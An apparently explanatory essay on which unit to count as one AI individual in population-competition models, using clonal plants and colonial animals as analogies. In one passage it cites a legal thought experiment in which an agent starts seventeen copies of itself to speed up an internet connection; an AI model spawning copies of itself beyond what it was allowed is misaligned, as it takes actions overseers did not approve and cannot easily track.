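# Counting AI individuals in population models: instances, deployments, weight sets and model families

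## Population models and what they count

A population model is an equation, or a small set of equations, that describes how the number of some kind of thing changes over time. Ecologists write such models for animals, plants and microbes, and other researchers have used them to describe one technology displacing another. The number is usually written N, and a modeler must decide what counts as one individual before giving N a value.

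Deciding what to count as one individual is easy for most animals but harder for artificial intelligence. Suppose a company runs a million copies of one AI model at once, all with the same trained weights, and a modeller wants to know whether AI systems could displace people from something both need, such as electricity or land. The modeller must enter a starting figure for the AI population. That figure could be 1, because there is one model, or 1,000,000, because a million copies are running. If the copies serve 2,000 business customers, each with its own set-up, 2,000 is also a reasonable answer.

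### Logistic growth

The simplest growth law makes a population grow in proportion to its own size. Affili (2021), in *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics*, traces the idea from Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits to Thomas Malthus, whose version has a fixed growth rate and therefore an exponential rise. Malthus also pointed out that resources run short. Pierre-François Verhulst later built that limit into the equation, and the result is logistic growth:

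dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K)

The left side is the speed at which N changes. On the right, r is the growth rate per unit while resources are plentiful, and K, the carrying capacity, is the number of units at which the population settles when it has no competitor. On an island that can feed 1,000 pigs, with r at 0.1 a year, a herd of ten grows by about one pig a year because there are few parents. A herd of 500 grows by 25 a year. A herd of 990 again grows by only about one a year, because there is almost no spare food. At 1,000 growth stops, and above 1,000 the herd shrinks. This slowing is called crowding, and it happens as units of the same population use up a limited resource they share.

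Affili describes the carrying capacity, K, as the number of individuals that the environment can support indefinitely. K is therefore a count, like N, and anyone who changes the unit of N must change K to match.

### Two populations and four outcomes

The two-population version, which LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* dates to the 1920s, carries the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. The University of Sheffield's *Interacting populations 1*, a textbook chapter, introduces it with red and grey squirrels. With humans as population 1 and AI as population 2, the equations are:

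dN1/dt = r1 N1 (1 − (N1 + α12 N2)/K1)

dN2/dt = r2 N2 (1 − (N2 + α21 N1)/K2)

N1 is the number of people and N2 is the number of AI units, however the modeller defines a unit. The growth rates r1 and r2 apply when neither population is short of resources. Because software does not reproduce biologically, r2 includes every way AI units increase, such as people starting more copies because the existing ones cover their costs. The equation assumes only that the increase is proportional to the number of existing units. K1 is the number of people the shared resources would support if there were no AI, and K2 is the number of AI units they would support if there were no people.

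The two αs are competition coefficients. α12 is how much one more AI unit slows human growth relative to one more human, and α21 is how much one more human slows AI growth relative to one more AI unit. The premise, as stated in lecture notes from West Virginia University, is that adding a rival has the same kind of effect as adding one of your own, possibly at a different strength. The textbook chapter *Direct competition and mutualism* writes α as the effect per head of the other species divided by the effect per head of one's own. If α12 is 0.5, two extra AI units slow human growth as much as one extra person does. Each α therefore converts between people and AI units, and its value depends on which AI unit is counted.

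Which population wins depends on whether each can grow from small numbers when the other has filled the available space. Suppose people have filled it, so that N1 equals K1, and a few AI units appear. Because N2 is close to zero, the bracket in the second equation is approximately 1 − α21 K1/K2. The AI population grows if this is positive, so AI can invade if α21 K1 is less than K2. By the same reasoning, a few people can repopulate a world full of AI units if α12 K2 is less than K1.

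Two yes-or-no conditions make four cases, and lecture slides from the University of Northern British Columbia (UNBC) give the outcome of each. The table applies these cases to an invented setting in which K1 is 1,000 people and K2 is 2,000 AI units.

| α12 | α21 | Can AI invade? | Can humans return? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1 | Yes (1,000 < 2,000) | No (1,600 > 1,000) | AI replaces humans |
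| 0.25 | 3 | No (3,000 > 2,000) | Yes (500 < 1,000) | Humans stay, AI dies out |
| 0.25 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Both persist, at about 667 people and 1,333 AI units |
| 0.8 | 3 | No | No | One eliminates the other, depending on the starting numbers |

Neither condition contains a growth rate. A population that doubles every week can still fail to invade if each unit of the incumbent population suppresses its growth strongly enough. Fast copying gets AI to the outcome sooner, and in the last row it also affects which starting numbers lead to which winner, but it does not by itself produce the outcome in the first row.

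Coexistence requires each population to slow its own growth more than it slows the other's. Lecture notes from Florida International University connect this condition to the principle of competitive exclusion, under which two species that use resources in exactly the same way cannot live together indefinitely. People need food and software does not, which leaves some room for coexistence (the third row), but less than there would be if they did not both need land and electricity.

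A common shortcut compares each α with 1 and skips the carrying capacities. It works when K1 and K2 are equal, or when the modeller has already rescaled each population to a fraction of its own K. When both coefficients lie below 1, each population can invade the other and they coexist. When both lie above 1, the population that starts larger survives and the other goes extinct. Affili, Dipierro and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Wars*, mistakenly give this second outcome for coefficients below 1.

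The UNBC slides note that the model has no age or genetic structure, so all units in N2 are interchangeable. This assumption matters a good deal for AI because, if the unit is a running copy, a ten-second chat and an agent that works for a month each add one to N2 while they run.

### Why people and pigs are easy to count

In *Majority consensus thresholds in competitive Lotka–Volterra populations*, Függer, Nowak and Rybicki (2024) present a version of the competition model that tracks each individual, with engineered bacteria in mind. An individual can become two, die, or meet another individual of either species in an encounter that kills one or both, so N changes in whole numbers. A unit counted this way must appear at one moment, disappear at another, and take part in the competition in between.

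A pig has one body, which is born once, dies once, eats and carries one genome, so a farmer who counts bodies and a geneticist who counts genomes will nearly always get the same number. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality named after a grove of genetically identical aspens, makes the same point about people, using the mountaineer Reinhold Messner as an example. Nobody who reads that Messner reached the summit of Everest asks whether his body, his mind or his motivation got there, because in humans these reliably go together.

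A count of people by genome can differ from a census, because identical twins share a genome and would be counted as one person. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a Brazilian paternity dispute in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father. Neither would admit it, and the court ordered both to pay child support. Cases like this are too rare to affect any population forecast.

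In software, this mismatch is normal. The closest thing to a genome is the list of trained numbers, and a million copies can share exactly the same list. A birth could be the end of a training run, the launch of a customer's service or the start of a chat. The company in the example has completed one training run but could easily host a million new chats in a morning. Death is just as ambiguous, because the trained numbers remain when a chat closes, and deleting one file that holds them leaves the other copies intact.

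Hardware is the least useful basis for counting AI individuals. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give two reasons why it makes a poor unit for large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. A single conversation can run on many machines, with one input going to a server in New York, the next to Texas and the third to California. A single GPU, the kind of processor these models run on, can also handle many conversations in parallel. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, adds that GPU clusters often interweave the computations for many chat responses. Counting processors is a sensible way to measure the resource that AI systems compete for, but it gives little indication of how many systems there are.

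### Four candidate units

An *instance* is one running copy of a model processing one stream of input and output, such as a chat with one user. It corresponds to what Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, regardless of which machines run it.

A *deployment* is a model that an operator has set up for lasting use, together with its instructions, tools and memory. A bank's customer-service assistant is one deployment, though it may run thousands of instances at noon and none at 4 a.m.

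A *weight set* is the particular collection of numbers, often many billions, that a trained neural network uses to compute. Many identical files can hold the same weight set, much as many printed copies can hold the same novel.

A *model family*, or lineage, is a set of weight sets related by descent, meaning that developers made one from another by further training, merging, or training on another model's outputs. *The Pando Problem* suggests that it may be natural to treat a model as one individual if it keeps a fairly consistent character and name through continual updates, and that individual would be a family.

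For the company with a million running copies and 2,000 customer set-ups, N2 is 1,000,000 if we count instances, 2,000 if we count deployments and 1 if we count weight sets. If the company trained this model from last year's version and keeps both in service, there are two weight sets in one model family.

Arbel and colleagues arrive at a similar list from a legal problem. They imagine an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's model family, that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and they ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. They also note that Anthropic trains Claude to have certain values, and ask which Claude that is: the base model, each fine-tuned deployment or each conversation. They point out that a developer who copies an AI has to choose what to copy, and the choices correspond to three of the units. Copying only the weights doesn't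 increase the number of weight sets, because the copied weights are identical. Copying the system prompt (the standing instructions) as well and launching the copy as a separate service adds one deployment. Copying the whole conversation so far and letting both versions continue adds one instance.

Much of the writing on how to count AI systems has a purpose other than measuring a population. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user is talking to a virtual entity tied to a conversation-based memory thread. A thread can outlast an instance, since a service may hand a conversation from one model to another partway through. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, propose four levels of analysis, partly by analogy with software. Beckmann and Butlin ask which entity, if any, has a mind, and they allow that no single answer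 may be clearly correct. Arbel and colleagues look for bundles of stable goals that a court could target with a penalty. A population modeller can leave minds and penalties aside and ask which things multiply, stop and use up the shared resource. The best unit for that purpose may not be the entity that has a mind or the one a court should fine.

The Lotka–Volterra equations treat N as a continuous quantity. This is harmless when N is a million, but when N2 = 1 the equations will soon predict a fractional count, such as 1.3 weight sets. Versions that use only whole individuals avoid this problem and also include chance. Függer and colleagues study a case in which the two species have identical rates, every fight kills both parties, and competition within a species is as strong as competition between species. The probability that the initially larger species survives then equals its share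 of the starting population, so a species that starts with 60 individuals against 40 has a 60 percent chance of surviving.

### Counting units and groupings

A counting unit is the thing that adds one to N when it appears. A second decision, the *grouping*, determines which units belong to the same population and share one equation, and therefore which N goes up. Demographers routinely make both decisions when they count persons and write either one equation for the whole world or a separate one for each country. A birth adds one to the world's N under the first grouping and to a single country's N under the second.

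Suppose company A runs a million instances of its model and company B runs half a million instances of a different one. A modeller who counts instances can put them all in a single AI population, with N2 at 1,500,000, or give each company its own equation, with N2 at 1,000,000 and N3 at 500,000. The second option requires four more competition coefficients, two of them for the effect of A's and B's instances on each other. The unit is an instance in both versions, but rivalry between the two companies' instances is part of the crowding within the single population, and becomes competition between populations when each company has its own equation.

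Affili and colleagues model two populations that do not differ in kind. Their model describes a civil war, so all the individuals belong to one species and live off the same resources, and the derivation assumes that each consumes the same amount whichever side it is on. They write a separate equation for each side because one side attacks the other. Later they reuse the equations for two computer companies, one of which spreads a virus against the other's operating system. There N stands for a company's capital, so the counting unit is a unit of money, and the units are grouped by owner.

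With AI, decisions about grouping and counting are easy to confuse because shared weights seem to bear on both. Someone who says that AI is one thing because all the copies are the same model has moved from a claim about grouping to a claim about counting. Identical weights are a decent reason to give a million instances a single equation, since the instances are likely to need similar resources, but N2 is still a million. To reduce it to 1, the modeller needs a separate argument that the population model should track the appearance and disappearance of weight sets rather than running copies.

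Modellers also do not have to group instances by their weights. Arbel and colleagues note that what looks like a single agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models. A modeller who wants to know which operator's agents will dominate a market could reasonably put all of one operator's instances in the same population, whatever weights they run on.

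## Clonal plants: counting shoots or whole clones

Botanists disagreed about how to count plants that copy themselves long before anyone ran copies of a trained model. Clarke (2012), in *Plant individuality*, quotes Richard Bradley, who in 1721 described each twig of a tree as a separate plant growing on another, and Alexander Braun, who held in 1853 that the shoot is the true individual. More recently, most botanists have treated a whole clone, which can be the size of a forest, as one plant.

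### Modules, ramets and genets

A plant grows by adding more of the same part, and many plants can do so indefinitely, whereas a pig stops growing once it reaches a fixed adult form. A coconut palm produces new leaves at its crown as old ones drop off below, and an oak adds shoots in a branching pattern. Botanists call the repeated part a module. It usually contains a meristem, tissue whose cells keep dividing and can develop into any part of the plant. Clarke's earlier chapter, *Plant Individuality and Multilevel Selection Theory*, estimates that organisms built from modules, including fungi and corals, make up well over half of the Earth's biomass.

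Some species grow whole new plants as well as new parts. A strawberry sends out a runner that roots and becomes a new plant, and a quaking aspen sends out long roots that sprout new trunks. Each physically coherent shoot or plant that clonal growth produces is a *ramet*. A *genet* is all the ramets that grew from one fertilised egg.

The best-known genet is Pando, a stand of quaking aspen in Utah. *Post-glacial biogeography of trembling aspen inferred from habitat models and genetic variance* puts it at 43 hectares, 47,000 stems and about 6,000 tonnes. A forester could count it as 47,000 ramets or as one genet.

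The choice also changes what counts as a death, because a genet dies only when its last ramet does. A fire that killed 10,000 of Pando's trunks would add 10,000 deaths to a count of ramets and none to a count of genets. The choice affects recorded ages too. *Longevity of clonal plants* (De Witte and Stöcklin, 2010) describes a black spruce that researchers dated in 1981 at about 300 years. Twenty years later, another team used molecular markers to date a genet of the same species, with several stems, at more than 1,800 years.

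### Pando's age, and whether its trunks differ

Tree rings cannot date a clone whose first trunk has rotted away, so geneticists use mutations instead. When a cell divides, it occasionally miscopies its DNA. In a plant, the error can spread from a meristem into new shoots and even into seeds, whereas an error in a pig's skin or muscle cell is lost when the pig dies. The ramets of an old genet therefore slowly become genetically different from one another.

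*Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree* shows how to estimate the age of ordinary aspen clones from mutations. Let μ be the yearly chance of a mutation in one copy of a given stretch of DNA. Each trunk carries two copies, so two trunks whose lineages parted T years ago should differ at a proportion 4μT of the stretches examined. Dividing the measured proportion by 4μ gives the clone's estimated age. The researchers examined 14 stretches in 719 ramets from 20 clones, and counted a mutation only if two repeat tests confirmed it. If the assumed μ is half the true rate, the estimated age will be twice the true age.

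*Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando*, a preprint that the journal eLife published with its reviews, puts Pando's age between 12,000 and 37,000 years. An October 2024 version gave 16,000 to 80,000, according to Live Science's *Pando*. Much of the uncertainty comes from detecting the mutations. The team sequenced 12 of its samples eight more times and found that a single pass had recovered only about a fifth of the mutations. Either the method misses about 80 percent of the real mutations, or only 20 percent of those it detects are real. The published range is meant to cover both possibilities.

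Neither reviewer was reassured. One noted that a mutation needed to appear in only two of the eight repeats to count. The other argued that the data cannot date the clone at all, because the sequencing was too shallow and the mutation rate came from a different tree species. Trunks close together should share more mutations than trunks far apart, but across the whole stand the correlation between distance and sharing was only −0.02. The team suggests that fast-growing roots have mixed the clone, or that many mutations never pass into new trunks. The second reviewer thinks it more likely that a large share of the detections were false. eLife's editors called *Mosaic of somatic mutations* useful but its evidence on age incomplete, so even the lower estimate of 12,000 years is uncertain.

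Nobody in this exchange disputes that Pando is one genet, and one reviewer praised how clearly the data separate it from its neighbours. How much its trunks differ is still an open question. According to *Somatic Evolution of Stem Cell Mutations in Long-Lived Plants*, mutations that arise in stem cells at the shoot tip often take over large sectors of such plants as they branch, so it would be surprising if Pando's 47,000 trunks were all exact copies.

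### Harper's two-level count

John Harper, a British plant ecologist, found a use for both numbers. He sketched the approach with James White in 1974 and developed it in a 1977 book. A population has some number of genets, and each genet has some number of parts. Clarke gives Harper's equation for the size of one genet:

g(t+1) = g(t) + B − D

Here g is the number of modules in the genet, B is the number that appear between one survey and the next, and D is the number that die. The modules can be leaves, shoots or trunks, depending on what is easiest to count, and demographers most often choose ramets. They mark off a plot, come back at regular intervals and note whether each new plant grew from a seed or from an existing plant. A seedling starts a new genet, while a plant on the end of a runner adds one to g for the genet it grew from.

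Suppose a meadow has 50 genets of 20 shoots each, or 1,000 shoots. A hard winter that kills six shoots in every genet leaves 50 genets and 700 shoots. A landslip that buries 15 whole genets also leaves 700 shoots, but only 35 genets. A botanist who counted only shoots would record the same loss in both cases, although the landslip destroyed 30 percent of the meadow's genetic lines and the winter destroyed none.

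Harper counted shoots to measure the success of genets. He treated a new shoot as growth of the genet, like a new branch, and used growth as a proxy for reproduction because a genet with twice as many shoots will normally produce about twice as many seeds.

### The case for genets

The ecologist Daniel Janzen took this view further in 1977. For part of the year, many aphids reproduce without mating, and the daughters are genetic copies of their mother. Unlike sex, this kind of reproduction doesn't put genes into new combinations. According to Clarke, Janzen argued that these aphids are parts of one large individual scattered across space and time. His other example was the dandelion, which commonly sets seed without fertilisation. On his account, thousands of dandelions descended from one plant in this way are physically separate parts of a single individual.

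There are good reasons to count the genet as the individual. A genet is conceived once and dies once, as a person does. Clonal growth also makes sense as a benefit to the genet, since a plant spread over a hillside reaches more patches of good soil and is less likely to lose everything in one accident. The earlier chapter by Clarke compares this growth to a cow's. A cow that eats a lot of grass gains millions of cells, each with a full set of genes, and biologists don't count those cells as offspring. If an aspen spreading across a valley is growing in the same way, then the number of Pando's trunks, 47,000, measures the size of one individual.

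There is also an evolutionary argument for counting genets. Natural selection requires heritable differences. If all the ramets in a genet are genetically identical, replacing one with another doesn't change the genetic make-up of the population, so a biologist studying evolution can ignore the replacement.

### The case for ramets

Torbjörn Fagerström, a Swedish ecologist, argued in 1992 that the origin of a new plant matters less than what it can go on to do. An aspen that grew from a root can live on its own, flower, set seed and send out roots that produce more aspens. An aspen can do these things whether it started as one cell or many. On Fagerström's view, a ramet has two kinds of offspring, seeds and new ramets, and its fitness is the sum of the two, usually weighted by how closely each kind is related to the parent.

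Ramets also behave more like familiar organisms. They mature and grow old, while it is hard to say what stage of life a genet is in. They are also fairly independent, which weakens the comparison with the cow, whose cells cannot separate from it and produce new cows. Burrowing animals and rot often cut the roots between aspen trunks, and the isolated trees usually stay healthy.

Some botanists count modules instead of ramets because they consider modules the smallest parts that can reproduce. The argument against counting genets is the same whether one counts ramets or modules.

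### Hydrilla in Florida

The waterweed *Hydrilla verticillata* is a hard case for anyone who counts only genets. As Clarke notes, all the Hydrilla in Florida is female, so it cannot produce seed there. It spreads by tubers and by buds called turions, which drop off and grow into new plants, and it has choked waterways across the state. Yet under a strict genet count, its fitness in Florida is zero, because only new genets count as offspring and it produces none. If all the plants in a lake descend from one seed, N stays at 1 as they spread from the first bud to fill the lake.

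Harper's method only partly solves the problem with counting genets. A demographer who used it would see g rise sharply. But Harper treated g as a measure of success on the grounds that more shoots mean more seeds, which isn't true in Florida.

Supporters of the genet view reply that Hydrilla is doing well only in the short run. Without sex it cannot make new combinations of genes, so a change in the environment could eliminate it while sexual competitors adapt. Supporters of the ramet view answer that mutations within the clone, and selection among the shoots that carry them, might partly replace sex. The evidence is inconclusive, and both sides can cite comparisons of extinction or diversification rates in sexual and asexual groups. Researchers who looked for a build-up of mutations in clonal plants did not find especially high levels, perhaps because these plants repair their DNA well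 or because selection removes the damaged shoots.

The long-run argument does little to help predict whether Hydrilla will displace native plants from a lake in the next ten years. Its shoots shade the native plants, and a population equation in which N stays at 1 can't represent the lake filling up. Ramets are clearly the better unit for that question, or perhaps the total mass of the plant.

### What goes wrong with each count

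Clarke calls the choice between counting genets and counting ramets the demographer's dilemma. The choice matters because the two counts are no longer mathematically equivalent when the model includes crowding, as Pedersen and Tuomi showed in 1995. Clarke argues that a botanist who counts only genets will sometimes make false predictions about evolution, while one who counts only ramets can predict correctly but still get the cause wrong.

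The argument uses an equation that George Price published in 1970. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Each unit has a trait value z, such as its leaf length, and leaves w successors. A bar marks a population average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z), the covariance of w and z, measures selection among the units and is positive when units with a high z leave more successors. In the last term, Δz is the difference in z between a unit and its successors, and E is the average over all units. If every unit breeds true, Δz is zero and the last term disappears.

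Suppose a field contains two genets, A and B, with 100 shoots each. Ten of A's shoots carry a mutation that makes them spread faster, and none of B's do. In one season an ordinary shoot becomes two shoots and a mutant becomes four. A grows to 220 shoots, of which 40 are mutants, and B grows to 200.

For a botanist who counts genets, z is the share of a genet's shoots that are mutant, which is 0.1 in A and 0 in B, and w is the factor by which its shoots multiply, which is 2.2 for A and 2.0 for B. The covariance of w and z is 0.005, and dividing it by the average w of 2.1 gives a predicted rise in the mutant share from 5 percent to 5.2 percent. The true share is 40 out of 420, or 9.5 percent. The prediction is too low because the botanist assumed that each genet keeps the same make-up as it grows, while the mutant share inside A rose from 10 percent to 18 percent, a change that belongs in the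 last term of Price's equation.

In this example the mutation helps both the shoot and the genet, so the genet count underestimates the change. If a mutation helped a shoot at the expense of its genet, the genet count would overestimate how strongly selection among genets was removing it. Both errors require heritable differences among the shoots. A million instances of one weight set come much closer to having no such differences than the shoots of an old aspen do.

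To illustrate the opposite mistake, Clarke imagines ramets whose roots connect them into groups that share resources. Some ramets carry a mutation for fast growth, which they fuel with the shared resources without contributing any. The table gives invented shoot counts for two such groups before and after one season.

| | Ordinary shoots | Freeloading shoots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 80 → 240 (×3) | 20 → 70 (×3.5) |
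| Group 2 | 20 → 20 (×1) | 80 → 96 (×1.2) |
| Both groups | 100 → 260 (×2.6) | 100 → 166 (×1.66) |

In both groups the freeloaders multiplied faster than their neighbours. Their share of all shoots still fell from 50 percent to 39 percent, because most of them were in group 2, where few shoots added to the shared food store. A botanist who ignores the groups sees ordinary shoots multiply by 2.6 and freeloaders by 1.66, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that the mutation harms the shoots that carry it.

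Price's equation can show this if the covariance is itself divided in two:

Cov(w, z) = E(Cov within each group) + Cov(W, Z)

W is a group's average growth, Z is its share of freeloaders, and z is 1 for a freeloader and 0 for an ordinary shoot. The within-group part is +0.056, so selection within groups favours freeloaders. The between-group part is −0.291, because the group with more freeloaders grew much less. Dividing their sum, −0.235, by the average growth of 2.13 gives the fall of 11 percentage points in the overall share of freeloaders.

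Clarke calls this second mistake philosophical because the ramet count gave the right numbers, but it may also lead to wrong forecasts. A botanist who used the growth factors of 2.6 and 1.66 for the next season would predict a freeloader share of 29 percent. If each group keeps its own growth factors, the actual share will be 33 percent. The ramet count stays accurate only if the botanist remeasures ramet fitness every season.

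### Physically connected shoots as a third unit

The groups in the table are sets of connected shoots, which need not be genets. Tuomi and Vuorisalo proposed in 1989 that the right thing to count is sometimes the structural unit, a set of physically connected parts that affect one another's chances of surviving and reproducing. If water and sugar move freely between shoots, no shoot can do much better than the rest, and genetic differences between them will not lead to selection.

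A structural unit can be smaller than a genet. If the roots connecting two halves of an aspen clone rot, the clone becomes two structural units but remains one genet. A structural unit can also be larger than a genet, because aspen roots often fuse with the roots of other clones. One field study that Clarke cites found grafts between genets to be as common as grafts within one. Counting the structural units in Pando would take extensive digging, because trunk counts and DNA tests don't show which roots are connected.

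Even digging up the connections between shoots might not be enough to settle the count, because a connection may not carry any resources. *Cooperation and Competition in Heterogeneous Environments* (Mágori, Oborny and colleagues, 2003) describes how species differ in this respect. A young houseleek detaches from its parent. Creeping buttercup keeps its runners, but no material passes along them. In one species of aster, connected shoots can become independent again if the link is damaged. In white clover, resources travel quickly and far between shoots.

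Where resources do flow between shoots, they may go to the weak or to the strong, patterns Clarke calls egalitarian and capitalistic. In egalitarian plants, struggling shoots get extra help, which evens out their differences. Goldenrod is capitalistic. Abrahamson and colleagues reported in 1991 that sister shoots compete for nutrients from their parent and that large shoots do better than small ones. These shoots therefore compete through the physical connection between them, even though they belong to one genet. The same researchers argue that capitalistic sharing is an adaptation to poor environments because it helps the genet use resources more efficiently. Hellström and colleagues proposed in 2006 that it evolves where resources are patchy, since the genet then wastes less on shoots in poor spots.

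Mágori and colleagues built a model to find out when sharing should evolve. Sharing helps a clone with one shoot on rich ground and one on poor if the poor shoot gains more from a transfer than the rich one loses. The full model has many sites, each rich or poor, whose quality changes over time. Every clone has a fixed rule for how much of its intake each shoot puts into a common pool, which the clone's shoots then divide equally. The researchers introduced clones with different rules and recorded which could invade.

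When new shoots could land anywhere, complete independence did best in every realistic habitat. When shoots could spread only to neighbouring sites, sharing had an advantage where rich sites were rare and did not stay rich for long. The model leaves out seeds and treats all shoots of a clone as connected, so it cannot be used to predict which rule a given species will follow. Its results still give a reason to expect both cooperation and rivalry among shoots with the same genes.

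### An experiment on crowding

Crowding can also change which genets leave descendants. Van Kleunen, Fischer and Schmid tested this in *Three generations under low versus high neighborhood density affect the life history* (2005), using *Ranunculus reptans*, a small lakeshore relative of creeping buttercup. They collected 40 genets around Lake Constance, let them multiply, and planted 16 trays with 40 shoots each and 16 with 200 each. They pollinated the flowers by hand and kept the lines at the same two densities for three generations of seed. Two of the crowded lines dried out. The researchers then grew 439 descendants without competition, so that any remaining differences would be inherited.

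Plants from the crowded lines had 7.7 percent fewer branches per shoot than plants from the sparse lines. This was the only one of eight traits whose averages differed by a statistically significant amount, so the evidence that crowding had favoured some genets over others is modest. Plants from the crowded lines averaged 49.0 shoots and those from the sparse lines 45.7, a difference that chance could easily produce.

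Density had a larger effect on how much the lines varied by chance. The proportion of shoots that flowered varied about 43 times as much among the sparse lines as among the crowded lines. The researchers attribute this to genetic drift, random change in a population's genetic make-up that is stronger in small populations. They write that the population size that matters for drift is the number of genets.

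In the first generation, a crowded tray was planted with five times as many shoots as a sparse one, but all the shoots came from the same 40 genets. If those genets were equally common in the stock, a sparse tray would have held about 25 of them and a crowded tray nearly all 40, only 1.6 times as many. In later generations each seedling was a new genet, so both counts rose together and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also compared genets with one another, so it does not show whether connected shoots of one clone compete. Still, although shoots are the right unit to count for predicting crowding, a botanist may need the number of genets to predict how much chance will matter.

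### Individuality in degrees

To resolve the dilemma, Clarke first asks why it is safe to count pigs and ignore their cells. Every pig begins as one cell, so its cells start out genetically alike. Mutations in most of its body cannot reach its offspring, and its skin keeps its cells from moving into other pigs. As a result, selection among a pig's cells hardly affects later generations. Clarke proposes that anything with this effect helps to make a collection of parts into an individual, even if it looks nothing like its equivalent in an animal.

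Several mechanisms may make a plant, or part of one, an individual. In a fern, all the cells in a growing tip descend from a single cell, which leaves little room for rival cell lines. Flowering plants have layered tips, and a mutant cell line can spread within its layer but not beyond it. Root connections make a group of shoots more of an individual if they even out resources, but less of one if they favour the strongest shoots. All of these mechanisms vary in strength, so individuality comes in degrees, and a shoot (ramet) and its whole clone (genet) can both have some. Clarke therefore recommends measuring selection at every level where such mechanisms appear.

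Clarke concedes that field evidence for selection among the parts of a plant is thin and that most of the work on it has been theoretical. If such selection is usually weak, genet counts will work better than the argument suggests. Clarke replies that mutations can also spread through a plant by chance, and that a genet with mixed branches will produce mixed seed whether or not selection caused the mixing. The unsettled findings from Pando show how hard it is to measure how much mixing there is in a real clone.

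In *Plant Individuality*, Yilmaz and Dupré (2025) object to making selection the test at all. They look instead at how a plant coordinates its parts through hormones and the movement of sugars and minerals. A biologist who studies how Pando's trunks share nutrients may sensibly treat the whole clone as one individual. One who studies a scent signal that reaches only nearby trunks may do better to treat each trunk separately. Yilmaz and Dupré compare this to counting the rivers in the Amazon system, which has no correct answer, although some ways of dividing the system up would be silly.

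If a genet is an individual to a moderate degree, a modeller still doesn't know whether to add 1 or 500 to the population size, N. Clarke's test also picks out the unit for tracking changes in inherited traits, which can differ from the unit for tracking how space is occupied. If Florida's Hydrilla had come from one seed and some mechanism kept all its shoots identical, it would pass the test as one individual but would shade the native plants just as much.

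## Colonial animals: counting members, colonies or supercolonies

An aspen trunk that loses its connection to the rest of the clone can usually survive on its own. The members of many animal colonies cannot, because each does only one job, and most members of insect colonies never breed. The ants in a colony are also relatives rather than genetic copies, unlike the stems of a clonal plant.

### Siphonophores, corals and bryozoans

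The Portuguese man o' war looks like a single jellyfish but is a siphonophore, a floating colony of attached members called zooids. The zooids all bud from the product of one fertilised egg, so they have the same genes, but they take very different forms. Some catch prey with long tentacles, some digest it and pass the food around, and some produce eggs or sperm. A digesting zooid could not catch a fish on its own.

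Biologists call the parts of a Portuguese man o' war zooids rather than organs because each corresponds to a whole polyp or jellyfish in related species. That ancestry matters little when estimating how many fish the men o' war in a bay will eat. A man o' war that doubles its zooids has grown larger, just as a pig grows by adding cells, so the population count N should rise only when another man o' war appears.

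The choice matters more when biologists compare species. According to Clarke (2010), in *The Problem of Biological Individuality*, biologists regard the man o' war's float as merely analogous to the floats of some relatives, because those relatives are individuals and the man o' war is a colony. Analogous structures have the same function but are not the same inherited part. Clarke also lists 13 properties that biologists have proposed as the mark of an individual, including these three: a life cycle that passes through a narrow bottleneck such as a single cell, physical separateness, and the ability to accept its own tissue and reject foreign tissue. A whole man o' war has at least the first two.

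Corals are harder to count because their members are more self-sufficient. A reef-building coral grows by copying polyps, small tube-shaped animals with a mouth and a ring of tentacles. Living tissue joins the polyps and carries food between them, but each polyp can feed itself and, in most species, breed. Some corals under stress shed polyps that can settle elsewhere and start new colonies.

Suppose a storm breaks up a branching coral of 5,000 polyps, and six fragments of 400 polyps each survive and reattach to the reef. The number of polyps has fallen from 5,000 to 2,400 and there is still only one genet, but a conservation report that counted colonies would show a sixfold increase in the population, from one to six.

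Bryozoans, which form lacy crusts on rock and seaweed, fall between siphonophores and corals. Most of their zooids feed themselves, but many species also have zooids that defend the colony with a snapping beak and cannot eat. A count of zooids adds the two kinds together. Ecologists who study competition for space among corals and bryozoans often avoid the problem by measuring how much surface each species covers.

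### Ants: workers and colonies

Ants have separate bodies, which makes them easy to count. In most species each worker grows from its own fertilised egg. A male ant has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter, so full sisters share on average three quarters of their genes by descent. Workers in a colony share less on average if the queen mated with several males or the colony has several queens.

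*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022) puts the world's ants at about 20 quadrillion (20 × 10¹⁵), give or take 5 quadrillion. The researchers drew on 489 studies. They used samples of all the ants in a measured area of leaf litter to calculate an average density for each type of habitat, then multiplied it by the habitat's total area. This gave 3 quadrillion ants foraging on the ground. Ants in trees and ants that stay in the nest make up the rest. The estimate leaves out eggs, larvae, queens and males, so it is in effect a count of workers.

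There are about 2.5 million ants for each person, but all the ants together weigh only about a fifth as much as all the people.

The number of colonies is much less certain. There are 20 trillion colonies if the average colony has 1,000 workers, but 200 billion if it has 100,000. Litter samples are not enough to determine the average colony size, because ants from several colonies can forage on the same square metre.

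Biologists still have good reason to prefer colonies for many purposes, because in most ant species the workers rarely or never have offspring. A typical colony reproduces by sending out winged queens and males, and a queen that mates and survives may found a new colony. Extra workers help the colony raise more queens and males, much as extra shoots help a genet set more seed. If workers are the units in Price's equation and none of them leaves successors, w is zero for all of them, and the equation gives no prediction because it requires dividing by the average of w. With colonies as the units, w is the number of daughter colonies, and the equation can describe selection among colonies in the usual way.

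A sterile worker can still be a sensible unit in a logistic growth equation, even though a queen lays the eggs. More workers bring home more food, which lets the colony raise more larvae into workers.

### The Argentine ant at home and abroad

The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, is about two millimetres long and comes from South America. Its nests contain many queens, which walk to a new site nearby with groups of workers instead of flying off to found colonies, so the colony spreads over more and more nests. The species probably reached the United States in the 1890s on ships carrying coffee or sugar, and it has since displaced native ants in much of coastal California.

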